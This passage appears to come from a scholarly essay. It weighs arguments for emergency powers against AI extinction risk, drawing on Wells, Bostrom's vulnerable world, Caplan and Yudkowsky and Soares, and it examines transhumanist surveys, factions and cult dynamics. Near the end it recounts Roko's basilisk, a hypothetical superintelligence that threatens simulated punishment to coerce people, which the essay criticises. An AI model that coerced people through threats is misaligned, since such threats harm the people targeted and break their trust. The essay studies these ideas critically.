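Even people who expect nothing good from superintelligence can reach an authoritarian conclusion, because if one mistake could end humanity, almost any power that might prevent it seems worth having. In his 2010 essay, Hughes traced this attitude to the novelist H. G. Wells. He wrote that for Wells, as for many transhumanists, urgent catastrophic risks outweighed any preference for liberal democracy.

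### Wells's Air Dictatorship

Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933) is written as a history textbook from 2106. It describes a long economic slump, ten years of fighting and a plague that kills about half of humanity, though Hughes remembered the catastrophe as a nuclear war. The surviving operators of aircraft and ships form a Transport Union. In 1965 the Union organises a conference of scientists and technicians at Basra, and they go on to create a World-State.

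In a scene Wells set at an aerodrome near Rome, Fascists seize an aircraft factory and demand self-determination. The air police of an unelected government respond by dropping a gas that makes people unconscious for about 36 hours. The local commander has orders to use the gas only against armed resistance, but he dislikes priests and gases the Pope in the middle of a blessing. One of the falling containers kills a young priest. An enquiry later finds that the commander was biased.

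A second generation of rulers sets up the Air Dictatorship, which lasts nearly forty years. They rise by working harder than their rivals. They withdraw the old novels and plays, suppress the religions and jail people for "hate incitement". They also replace or disinfect every home in the world and wipe out cholera, typhus and many other diseases. They keep ruling even after they have achieved what they set out to do.

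In Wells's story, the government's own education department ends the dictatorship. Officials start sending back orders they think unwise, and when the council insists on obedience, the educators publish an argument that unquestioning obedience is harmful. Finally they lift a ban on naked athletics without asking. The council calls a conference to assert its authority and learns that nobody needs it any more. It retires with the thanks of mankind, and no supreme government replaces it.

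Wells's story is fiction, so it is no evidence that dictatorships end this way. The rulers set no date for giving up power, and they lost it only because they had let their subordinates learn to criticise them. The imaginary historian who thinks the good far outweighed the evil grew up in the world the dictatorship made. Wells's technicians also took over after a catastrophe that everyone had seen, whereas the modern argument is for granting emergency powers in advance, because of a forecast.

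### The expected-value argument

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0 and a good future lasting a million years has a value of 1. An emergency government that ruined twenty of those years would reduce the value of that future by 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002. It would be worth having if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than one in 50,000, which is why the argument for emergency powers can seem overwhelming.

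It is much weaker if the emergency government might never give up its power. Permanent tyranny would spoil the same enormous future that extinction would destroy, so the size of that future no longer settles the matter. The result depends on four quantities:

- p is the probability of extinction without the new power.
- r is the probability of extinction with it.
- t is the probability that the power becomes permanent tyranny, if humanity survives.
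- L is the share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy. It is 1 if tyranny is as bad as extinction, and more than 1 if tyranny is worse.

Leaving aside temporary costs, an emergency power is worth having if (1 − r)(1 − tL) is greater than 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction without the power, r is the risk with it, t is the chance that the power becomes permanent tyranny, and L is the share of the future's value that tyranny would destroy. Suppose the power would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the power is worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent tyranny is below about 5.3%. If tyranny would destroy half the value of the future, the limit rises to about 10.5%.

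The next example compares two emergency powers, again with invented numbers, and assumes that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. The narrow power removes 40% of the extinction risk and has a 1% chance of becoming permanent tyranny. The broad power removes 60% of the risk and has a 10% chance of becoming permanent tyranny.

| Choice | Expected value if extinction risk is 10% | Expected value if extinction risk is 90% |
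|---|---|---|
| No new power | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Narrow power | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Broad power | 0.86 | 0.58 |

If the chance of extinction is 10%, the broad power is worse than doing nothing, but if it is 90%, the broad power is the best of the three options. Two people who value freedom equally can therefore disagree about emergency powers because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

Tyranny could also arise without an emergency power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first country or company to build sufficiently advanced AI could overpower all others and stay dominant. It quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If the chance of permanent tyranny is already 10% without a new power, doing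 nothing in the first example is worth 0.81 instead of 0.90, and the new power would be acceptable with a chance of tyranny up to about 15%.

Nobody knows any of these probabilities, and the people who estimate them may be the ones who want the power. *Democratising Risk* urges scholars of human extinction to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and to make risk assessment more democratic. People who had to live under an emergency power could then at least dispute the estimates used to justify it, though those estimates could still be wrong.

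### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and he thought they had avoided a black one by luck. Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one, governments could not have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have destroyed a city.

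Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

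| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Constant surveillance and very effective policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Effective global governance |
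| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global agreement and enforcement |
| 0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody notices | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, though the first user might still miss the danger |

To show what preventing the first type could involve, Bostrom imagined a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to an AI for analysis. If the AI finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and may call the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. He estimated that the system would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

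He thought the public would probably want such a system after an attack had destroyed a few cities, and might even accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Another possible policy was to lock up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting an attack, which at the threshold means locking up 99 harmless people for each dangerous one. But if no attack came first, he thought governments might never act.

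Although the Panopticon is the best-known part of the paper, other parts are more relevant to superintelligence. In a note, Bostrom classified a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe machine and losing its lead to someone more reckless. The remedy for that type is an agreement among a few powerful actors. More domestic surveillance might not help, and he warned that it could worsen conflict between states. Superintelligence would become a type 1 problem only if individuals could build it on ordinary computers.

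Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis was true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He wrote that it gives a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but that he had not weighed this reason against all the others. He warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else dull and conformist. He also warned, as in his essay on singletons, that a bad world government might last forever. He suggested a system that would work only when several independent bodies gave permission, and recommended starting with narrow measures, such as letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

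These reservations are sincere, but his argument weakens them. The devastation he had in mind is much less severe than extinction, such as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Civilisation could recover from either, as Europe did from the Black Death. The loss of a million-year future cannot justify a permanent risk of tyranny if the disaster would not destroy that future.

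The other problem is that governments would need years to build a reliable surveillance system but, Bostrom argued, might have only days to act after someone published a dangerous discovery. They might therefore have to build the system beforehand and leave most of it unused. He called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that it would be risky even if nobody intended to activate it. Since the next black ball could come at any time, nobody could say when the danger had passed, and the emergency power would become a permanent part of government.

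### Caplan on lasting totalitarianism

In a chapter for the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could last. He used the term for governments that try to remake human nature and control every part of life. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

He thought the main totalitarian regimes had ended partly by accident. Nazi Germany lost a war it had chosen to fight. Communist rule was secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were better. Succession was the weak point, because new leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out foreign ideas, but then it would fall behind its rivals.

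A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its future leaders would have no better society to compare it with. Caplan also worried about brain scans that might expose doubters within the ruling party, genetic engineering that might make people obedient, and drugs that might keep a dictator alive. He thought better surveillance alone would not make totalitarianism last much longer, because officials could still hide their doubts.

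Caplan therefore had more reason to fear Bostrom's global governance than his cameras. But AI that analysed everything officials said, wrote and looked at for years might identify secret doubters without brain scans, so the Panopticon may be more dangerous than Caplan's argument implies.

He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admitted that these were guesses, and he had very few cases to go on, since the collapse of the Soviet bloc was really a single event. The large gap between the last two figures matters more than their exact values.

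Caplan's 25% can replace t in the earlier formula if the very long tyranny he describes is treated as permanent and as bad as extinction. A world government that removed all risk of extinction would then be worth having only if that risk was above 25%. If it only halved the risk, the threshold would be 40%. Caplan suggested that endless totalitarianism might be even worse than extinction, which would raise both thresholds.

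Emergency government may also be worse at preventing disasters than its supporters expect. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. People under such rulers are afraid to report bad news, because a warning can sound like disloyalty. But Caplan noted that Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly once he made them the economy's main priority. Totalitarian methods suit a known task that needs a lot of labour, but are less suited to finding out whether a new AI is dangerous, because that depends on engineers who are willing to say so.

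In a summary for the economics website Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated that people who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for a greater threat. He advised keeping many competing governments, which could still trade freely with each other. Bostrom had suggested to him that a democratic world government might be the best protection against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically, but that this didn't guarantee it would stay democratic.

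He conceded that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is "really doomed without decisive action". But he thought that people had usually exaggerated such dangers and that doing nothing was underrated. The wars on poverty he had in mind support this view, since poor countries that waited often grew rich anyway. The lesson is less useful for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from having waited too long.

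### Critics who also want global control

Hughes criticised transhumanists for letting the risk of catastrophe outweigh democracy, but he did not oppose strong global institutions. In the same 2010 essay, he complained about the "hand-wringing impotence" of international bodies in the face of genocide and weapons of mass destruction. In 2007 he had called for international action against dangerous software and discussed a police force for AI. Bostrom wanted the world to be able to stop states from using devastating technology, and Caplan would have had reason to worry about both men's positions.

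Hughes and Bostrom differed more about accountability. Hughes wanted elected governments to hold these powers. Bostrom had no objection to democratic control, but he wrote that, as far as his hypothesis was concerned, a dominant superpower could exercise them by imposing its will on everyone else. He also compared a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Under such a system, a democracy could lose its right to refuse even if the other countries were democracies too.

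### Enforcing a halt to superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed much more specific powers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted an international agreement to put every large collection of advanced computer chips where inspectors from several countries could monitor it. They suggested that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They also wanted governments to ban the publication of research into more powerful and efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and diplomacy failed, they argued that other countries should be ready to destroy it, by bombing if necessary, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

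Critics can fairly call parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan authoritarian. Governments would decide who could own a useful machine and what scientists could publish, and they might attack a country that had never agreed to the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the plan with arms control. Governments already restrict the materials for nuclear weapons and inspect each other's sites, and few people consider this tyranny.

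The comparison works best for the chips. Like enriched uranium, they are difficult to make, and very few households need more than eight of them. Inspectors can monitor large data centres without making anyone wear a camera. But businesses and hospitals also use such chips for ordinary purposes, which is not true of weapons-grade uranium, so inspections would affect much more of the economy.

The research ban also has a precedent, though a less comfortable one. Bostrom noted that a US law of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. The article's writer argued that when a few experts can forbid a subject, the nuclear establishment can carry on without public scrutiny. A ban on AI research would raise the same problem,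 since outsiders would struggle to check whether the danger still justified the ban.

Arms control gives the least support to the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan that allows attacks on countries outside the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds only the states that join it, and they can withdraw. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence anywhere would kill people everywhere, so no country can consent to the risk on behalf of the rest. This is a serious reply if they are right about the danger, but it also means that the most coercive part of their plan depends most heavily on their forecast.

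### Consent, legal limits, scope and an end date

An emergency power is less likely to become permanent tyranny if the people under it have agreed to it, courts or other independent bodies can restrain it, it covers only the specific danger, and it is set to expire. The proposals differ greatly in how well they meet these four conditions.

| Proposal | Consent | Legal limits | Scope | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
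| Wells's Air Dictatorship | None | Orders that its own officers exceed | Almost everything, including books and housing | None |
| Bostrom's Panopticon | The public might support it after an attack, but unwilling states could be forced to join | Checks on officers, and perhaps several bodies that must approve its use | Watches everyone in order to stop a few extreme crimes | None |
| Hughes's regulation | Elected governments and treaties | Ordinary law and licences | Dangerous software and very powerful machines | Voters can repeal it |
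| The halt proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares | States that sign, but not those they might attack | A treaty with inspectors from several countries | Advanced chips and AI research | When people can build superintelligence safely |

Hughes's programme does best on these tests, but it might do least to prevent extinction. Elected governments can repeal a safety law because it is expensive, and a treaty that every member can leave may fail when it is most needed. The halt does much better than the Panopticon on scope, but Bostrom used the Panopticon to illustrate a capability and did not recommend that any government build it now.

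Someone has to decide when researchers have met the condition for ending the halt. AI companies would have a reason to declare it met too early, and inspectors might delay because their jobs would end with the halt. One remedy would be to let the agreement expire every few years unless national legislatures renewed it. This would make permanent tyranny less likely and extinction somewhat more likely, because a single failed vote could restart the race. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should find that trade easy to accept, but Yudkowsky and Soares would not, because they think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

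Its scope could also grow if researchers found ways to train powerful AI on fewer chips, because inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller machines. In Bostrom's terms, a problem involving a few powerful actors would become one that any individual could cause, and only something like the Panopticon could then enforce the halt. The ban on publishing research is meant to prevent this by restricting scientists' freedom so that governments do not later have to monitor everyone's computer. The ban would have to keep working in every country for as long as the halt lasted.

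## What members believed and how the groups treated dissent

Hughes based his case against other transhumanists mostly on essays by a few writers, but he also had evidence about ordinary members. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007 about their politics and their hopes for technology.

### The association's surveys

Members chose whether to answer the surveys, so the results may overrepresent the views of the most active ones. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, counts more than 1,100 responses for 2004 and 2005 and says the respondents roughly matched the membership, 45% of whom lived in the United States. Reynolds noted that 90% of respondents in 2007 were male.

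In January 2006 some people on the Extropians' mailing list were calling the association socialist. Hughes (2006) replied in *Politics of the WTA* with the full results of the first two political surveys. The table adds up the labels that members chose.

| Group | Labels included | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Progressives, Greens, social democrats, American-style liberals, radicals, socialists, left anarchists, communists | 35% | 38% |
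| Free-market | Libertarians, European liberals, anarcho-capitalists, followers of Ayn Rand, supporters of a minimal state | 23% | 22% |
| Conservative | Conservatives, Christian Democrats, far right | 4% | 2% |
| Moderate | Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Future system | "Upwingers" and others who want a political system that does not exist yet | 8% | 10% |
| Other | Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | Not political | 15% | 12% |

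The left was the largest group in both years but fell well short of a majority. Libertarians made up a much smaller share here than among the Extropians, 56% of whom called themselves libertarian or anarchist in 2002.

In 2012 Hughes wrote that left-wing members had outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one in surveys he conducted in 2003, 2005 and 2007. The left's lead was smaller than that in the first two surveys, at 35% to 27% in 2003 (1.3 to one) and 38% to 24% in 2005 (1.6 to one). The 2005 lead reaches two to one only if European liberals are excluded from the right. The claim fits 2007 better. In *Transhumanist politics, 1700 to the near future* (2009), Hughes put the left at roughly 40% to 50% and the economic right at a quarter.

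He stressed different parts of the same result at different times. In 2006, to show that the association was not socialist, he pointed out that even a generous count put the left at less than 40%. By 2012 he was arguing that a wealthy minority had taken the movement away from its left-leaning members. Both readings are fair, but neither means the association was a left-wing organization.

In 2007, 16% of respondents called themselves technoprogressive. If all of them were on the left, they made up between a third and two-fifths of left-wing respondents, so technoprogressives like Hughes were a minority even there. Still, Carrico was too dismissive when he said very few transhumanists shared Hughes's economic views.

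The IEET reported that 48% of the more than 400 readers who answered its 2013 survey chose the technoprogressive label. The figure was 54% in its *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?* (2017). These figures are not evidence that the label spread after 2007, because the IEET was a technoprogressive organisation and attracted such readers. The 2013 survey does suggest that the two camps overlapped. Hughes reported that 40% of the technoprogressives were indifferent or opposed to Singularitarianism, which leaves about 60% who supported it to some extent.

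### The question about democracy

In 2005 and 2007 the association also asked respondents directly whether "multi-party democracies with civil liberties for individuals" were the best existing system, while allowing that people might devise better ones in the future. A third did not say yes. Hughes cited this in his 2010 essay as evidence that many transhumanists doubted whether ordinary people could decide what was good for them.

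A third is a large share, especially since the comparison was only with systems that exist today. But people could decline without favoring authoritarian rule. Anarchists, for example, reject every existing state. In the 2005 survey, 5% of respondents were left anarchists or anarcho-capitalists, 10% wanted some future political system, and 12% were not political, which makes 27% in all. The published totals do not show whether these were the same people who declined, though many of them had an obvious reason to decline.

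Some may even have wanted more democracy. The word "upwinger" comes from the futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, who used it for people who looked beyond left and right. He rejected authoritarian rule, and Hughes notes that he also wanted to replace elected representatives with direct electronic voting worldwide. A follower could have answered no believing that parliaments give people too little power.

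The two-thirds who said yes are no easier to interpret. A Singularitarian could believe that democracy is the best system anyone has tried and also that a superintelligence should replace it, and the question's opening clause almost encourages this answer. To test Hughes's charge, the association would have had to ask whether a machine that knew people's interests better than they did should be able to overrule them permanently. A comparison with the general public would also have helped. When the Pew Research Center polled 38 countries in 2017, 49% of people in the median country thought it would be good for experts to make decisions instead of elected officials, so doubts about democracy are not unique to transhumanists.

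Only 46% of the association's respondents in 2007 believed that humans and posthumans could live together "in one society and polity". Reynolds inferred that most members foresaw serious social conflict from the path they advocated. Some of the other 54% may not have known, but the result is uncomfortable for a movement whose left wing promised enhancement within a shared democracy. In the 2012 poll of 818 people that Pellissier (2012) describes in *Transhumanists*, 68.4% named an end to oppressive governments among their top ambitions. This is only mild evidence against authoritarian sympathies, because hardly anyone thinks of a government they support as oppressive.

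### The rationalists

The people most interested in friendly AI gradually moved from the transhumanist lists to Less Wrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its readers became known as the rationalist community because they shared an interest in reasoning more clearly. Volunteers have surveyed them in many of the years since.

| Political label | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 27.7% | 27.3% | 32% |
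| Social democratic | 38.9% | 16.4% | 22% |
| Libertarian | 25.2% | 33.9% | 25% |

The first two columns come from *2014 Survey Results* and *2022 Survey Results*. The third comes second-hand from *What will be the most popular political affiliation*, a question on a forecasting site. An early survey found more libertarians, and a reader commenting on *survey results* was surprised that they made up 45%.

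Small changes in these figures mean little. About 1,500 people answered in 2014, but only about 165 answered the politics question in 2022, and even a random sample of 165 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Wording also affects the results. In 2014 the organiser renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" without changing its description, and it gained about eight percentage points from the liberal option.

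The surveys show that libertarians were a large minority and conservatives were rare (4.5% in 2014). On a longer list of options in 2014, 29 people (1.9%) identified as neoreactionaries, who reject democracy in favour of hierarchical rule. In 2022, three people (1.8%) called themselves reactionary.

Most rationalists use political labels that are familiar in any democratic parliament, so it is unlikely that many of them want an ordinary dictatorship. The labels are weaker evidence of their views on rule by machines, because a person can vote for a social democratic party and still think that a friendly superintelligence should have the last word.

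### The 2009 board election

Hughes thought the association's leaders had come to represent its members badly. In his 2012 history, he wrote that libertarians and Singularitarians launched a campaign in 2009 to take over the board, "pushing out the Left" in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, led a project to build self-governing cities at sea. Hughes said the two factions had since won "extensive hegemony" over the transhumanist community, with support from Thiel's philanthropy.

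Members of the association, which by then called itself Humanity+, voted from 12 to 15 January 2009. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009) lists the results. Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra won seats for 2009 and 2010. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder received terms for 2009 only.

Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder were all connected with the IEET, so half the people on this list came from Hughes's organisation. The left's founders also did not lose their places at this election. A year later, IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, Hughes, Dvorsky and Treder were "stepping down" after eight years, and that Goertzel would chair the board. People don't usually describe an election defeat as "stepping down", though the phrase may be a polite way of saying that they gave up.

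Hughes's writing from the time fits badly with his later account. In April 2009, three months after the vote, he wrote of "the declining influence of the anti-statist right within transhumanism". He may have changed his mind later that year, or he may have been more optimistic in front of outsiders than he felt.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010) reprints the statement of Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, who was standing for the board. Vassar wrote about raising more than $150,000 for the 2007 Singularity Summit, moving the summit to New York and bringing graduate students into the movement full time. He did not describe a coup or mention economics or the left. Other candidates that year wrote about branding, student groups and recruiting in China and Russia. Candidates do not normally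 announce a factional takeover, so Vassar's omission proves little, but his statement does show that the institute's president wanted to help run the wider movement.

People outside the two factions saw a disagreement about respectability. *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009), a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, complained that Humanity+ was making itself unthreatening and had too much to say about policy and government. The blogger preferred "suitably outrageous extremes" and getting things done directly. A commenter on the IEET's notice called the departures a "formal 'divorce'" and welcomed them, hoping the IEET could now concentrate on practical policy and Humanity+ on visionary futurism. Another thanked Hughes for putting up with "all those rightists". Hughes himself had described a quarrel between members who wanted to make transhumanism less alarming and members who wanted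 to keep its radical ambitions.

Hughes's story is partly right, but "hegemony" is too strong. The left's best-known organisers had gone by 2010, and a libertarian close to Thiel had joined the board for a year. IEET's *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board* (2012) reports that two IEET fellows, the artist Natasha Vita-More and Goertzel, came first and second in the April 2012 board election. Neither was a technoprogressive of Hughes's type, since Vita-More had been president of the Extropy Institute and Goertzel had worked with the Singularity Institute. But Goertzel was also one of its most persistent critics, so his election counts against the claim that Singularitarians controlled the board.

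The contest for the board is weak evidence of authoritarian politics, because factions often compete for the boards of voluntary organizations and this organization held a vote.

### More, Thiel and neoreaction

Two prominent transhumanists wrote sceptically about democracy. Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute, argued in a 2004 essay that democratic arrangements "have no intrinsic value" and are useful only so far as they help people reach shared goals and protect their freedom. He hoped that people who transcended their biology could also "improve upon monkey politics". Hughes took this to mean that More looked forward to a minimal state that would no longer be democratic.

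Many convinced democrats also value democracy for its results. They think elections remove bad governments without bloodshed more reliably than anything else does. More's position gives him no objection in principle to another system that produced better results, which is the same gap Rubin found in Hughes's defence of liberty. More's test differs in that it includes freedom, so a despot would fail it.

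In "The Education of a Libertarian", which the Cato Institute published in April 2009, Peter Thiel wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He thought voters would not choose the free-market society he wanted, so he argued that libertarians should look for a way to escape politics "in all its forms". He suggested cyberspace, outer space and settlements on the ocean.

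Moving to a platform in the Pacific is different from seeking to rule others, because it does not take away anybody else's vote. But a settlement has an owner, and later residents may find that they cannot vote the owner out as they could their old government. Thiel himself did not stay out of politics. He supported Donald Trump's campaign in 2016 and later spent millions of dollars to help elect J. D. Vance to the Senate.

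Hughes wrote that both men criticised every form of government and had "never advocated enlightened despotism". But he worried that people who share their contempt for voters, and also expect technology to change everything, might draw a more authoritarian conclusion. He mentioned Russian transhumanists who supported Putin, though he did not say how many.

Neoreaction is the clearest example of that conclusion. The programmer Curtis Yarvin began setting out its ideas in 2007 on a blog he wrote as Mencius Moldbug. He argued that elections produce bad and dishonest government, and that a state should be run like a company, with a chief executive whom its subjects cannot vote out. Thiel's venture capital firm later invested in Yarvin's software business.

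Michael Anissimov defended friendly AI and democratic persuasion in 2007, worked as the Singularity Institute's media director, and then became a neoreactionary. By 2013 he was writing for More Right, whose name is a play on Less Wrong, and in 2015 he published a short book against democracy. His earlier case for a benevolent machine had rested on the corruption of human rulers, which is also a strong reason to oppose monarchy, so his later support for monarchy did not simply follow from it.

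Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, disavowed More Right in late 2013, after an article in the technology press linked the two movements. He replied that the site was not an acknowledged offspring of Less Wrong and that his community was explicitly on the side of the Enlightenment. That October, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, probably the most widely read rationalist blogger, had published a very long "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" that checked the neoreactionaries' historical claims one at a time.

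### Whether a few careers show a tendency

Thiel, Anissimov and Yarvin's other admirers in technology are easy to remember because their views are shocking. Journalists rarely write about defenders of friendly AI who kept voting for the Greens. To show that defenders of friendly AI tend toward authoritarian views, a critic would have to compare the current beliefs of everyone who defended it in, say, 2007 with those of programmers of similar age and background who never took an interest in it.

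The surveys are a poor substitute, and their results are mixed. Neoreaction was almost unknown to the general public in 2014, so 1.9% is probably far above its share of the population. Less Wrong attracted or tolerated such readers, perhaps because its members liked unusual arguments. But about 98% of respondents chose something else after years of exposure to the same essays.

Survey numbers are also a poor measure of influence, because one billionaire can affect politics more than a thousand ordinary members. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article, takes this approach and connects "up-wing" futurism with techno-utopian and authoritarian ideologies that have growing links to political power. A critic can reasonably argue that transhumanist ideas have helped powerful people justify ignoring voters. That claim concerns the people who took up the ideas, and it could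 be true even if most transhumanists supported democracy.

### Insularity, deference and authoritarian politics

Critics have often called these groups cults, a word that covers several distinct faults. Members of an insular group get most of their friends and information from inside it. Members of a deferential group accept claims because their leader made them. People with authoritarian politics want somebody to hold power that the people under it cannot take away. Insularity and deference need not go with authoritarian politics. Many monks live in insular, deferential communities and have no wish to govern anyone, while ministers who often argue with each other can run a dictatorship.

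Critics have also used the label too freely for it to be useful in distinguishing the groups. Carrico, for example, applied it to both sides of the original dispute. In *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), he mocked Hughes for enlisting Condorcet and Diderot on behalf of a "marginal Robot Cult", even though Hughes had spent years warning about the Singularitarians.

The organisations differed more in how they were run. Hughes and Yudkowsky both sat on the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2002, according to *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes, 2002). In a message from the same month, *WTA anti-Transhumanist Views?*, Yudkowsky praised the association for planning a membership structure and an elected board. He thought these would make it reflect its members more than its founders, unlike the Extropy Institute and his own Singularity Institute. He also said he would leave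 if the association's position papers began to describe the Singularity as "passivist millennialism".

It is normal for founders to control a charity. Donors can stop giving and staff can resign, but only the founders can replace the leaders. The institute therefore depended more than the association did on its founder's willingness to hear that he was wrong.

### Yudkowsky on how causes become cults

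In December 2007 Yudkowsky published a series of essays on group psychology, including "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult". He argued that a cause can go wrong without a bad idea or a wicked leader, because people naturally divide the world into insiders and outsiders. He compared keeping a group sane to keeping a house cool in hot weather, which works only while the air conditioner is running. On this view, people should ask how hard a group is working against the tendency to become a cult, rather than whether it is one.

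Other essays in the series described how the tendency works through an "affective death spiral", in which someone who admires an idea starts to credit it with benefits it does not have. Each supposed benefit makes the idea look more admirable, until any criticism seems perverse. He again compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each good thought about the idea leads on average to more than one further good thought, admiration grows without limit.

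"Evaporative cooling" compared a group that loses its doubters to a liquid that cools as its fastest molecules escape. When a group suffers a setback, its doubters are often the first to leave, so the group becomes more extreme even though none of the remaining members has changed their mind. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should be slow to drive out members who argue with them.

He also discussed Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a roomful of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of the subjects went along with the actors at least once. Conformity fell sharply when a single actor gave the right answer, so one person who dissents openly can make it easier for others to disagree.

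These essays gave members good tools for criticising their own leader, which would have been foolish for a leader who wanted only obedience. But the essays do not show that the group used those tools, since people can know about a bias and still have it, as Yudkowsky often said.

The lesson about doubters is hard to apply, as an exchange from the Extropians' list shows. Hughes said that people there had "routinely flamed" him for eight years for his socialist views, which he took as a sign that the list was unfriendly to the left. Crocker (2002), in *Politics of transhumanism and the WTA*, replied that Hughes had often expressed his views and others had often criticised them, and asked, "Isn't that the whole point of discourse?" Crocker was right that nobody had silenced Hughes. But if one side always gets the angrier replies, a list will lose members from that side even without a rule against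 them, and those who stay will sincerely report that everyone is free to speak.

In "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that rationalists should become as comfortable saying "I agree" as they were finding faults. He described an online appeal for money that he had run for a non-profit organisation. People who disagreed with it said so in public, while people who gave money told him privately, so anyone reading the mailing list would have thought that nobody supported him. This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a guru surrounded by worshippers, though a leader who feels that he gets too little agreement may misjudge how much he gets.

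### Roko's basilisk

The best-known example of Yudkowsky using his authority came on 23 July 2010, when a Less Wrong member called Roko published a disturbing argument. It went roughly as follows:

1. A future friendly superintelligence would want to have existed sooner, because every day of delay costs lives.
2. It might therefore punish people who had known this and had not given all they could to bring it about. If they were dead, it could punish detailed simulations of them.
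3. People who worked this out in advance would be frightened into helping, which would give the machine its reason to carry out the threat.

According to this argument, only people who have heard of the threat are in danger, so readers named the argument after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

Roko's reasoning is poor. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot make it exist any earlier, so it would gain nothing by doing so. Roko relied on unusual decision theories, which Less Wrong readers liked to discuss, in which an agent may carry out a threat because others predicted that it would. Even under those theories, the machine gains nothing by threatening a person who refuses to respond to threats. A machine that tortured people for failing to donate would also not be friendly in any ordinary sense.

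Yudkowsky replied angrily, calling Roko an idiot, partly in capital letters. He deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for about five years. Some readers had reportedly lost sleep over the idea. In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never believed the argument was correct, but was shocked that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would immediately publish it.

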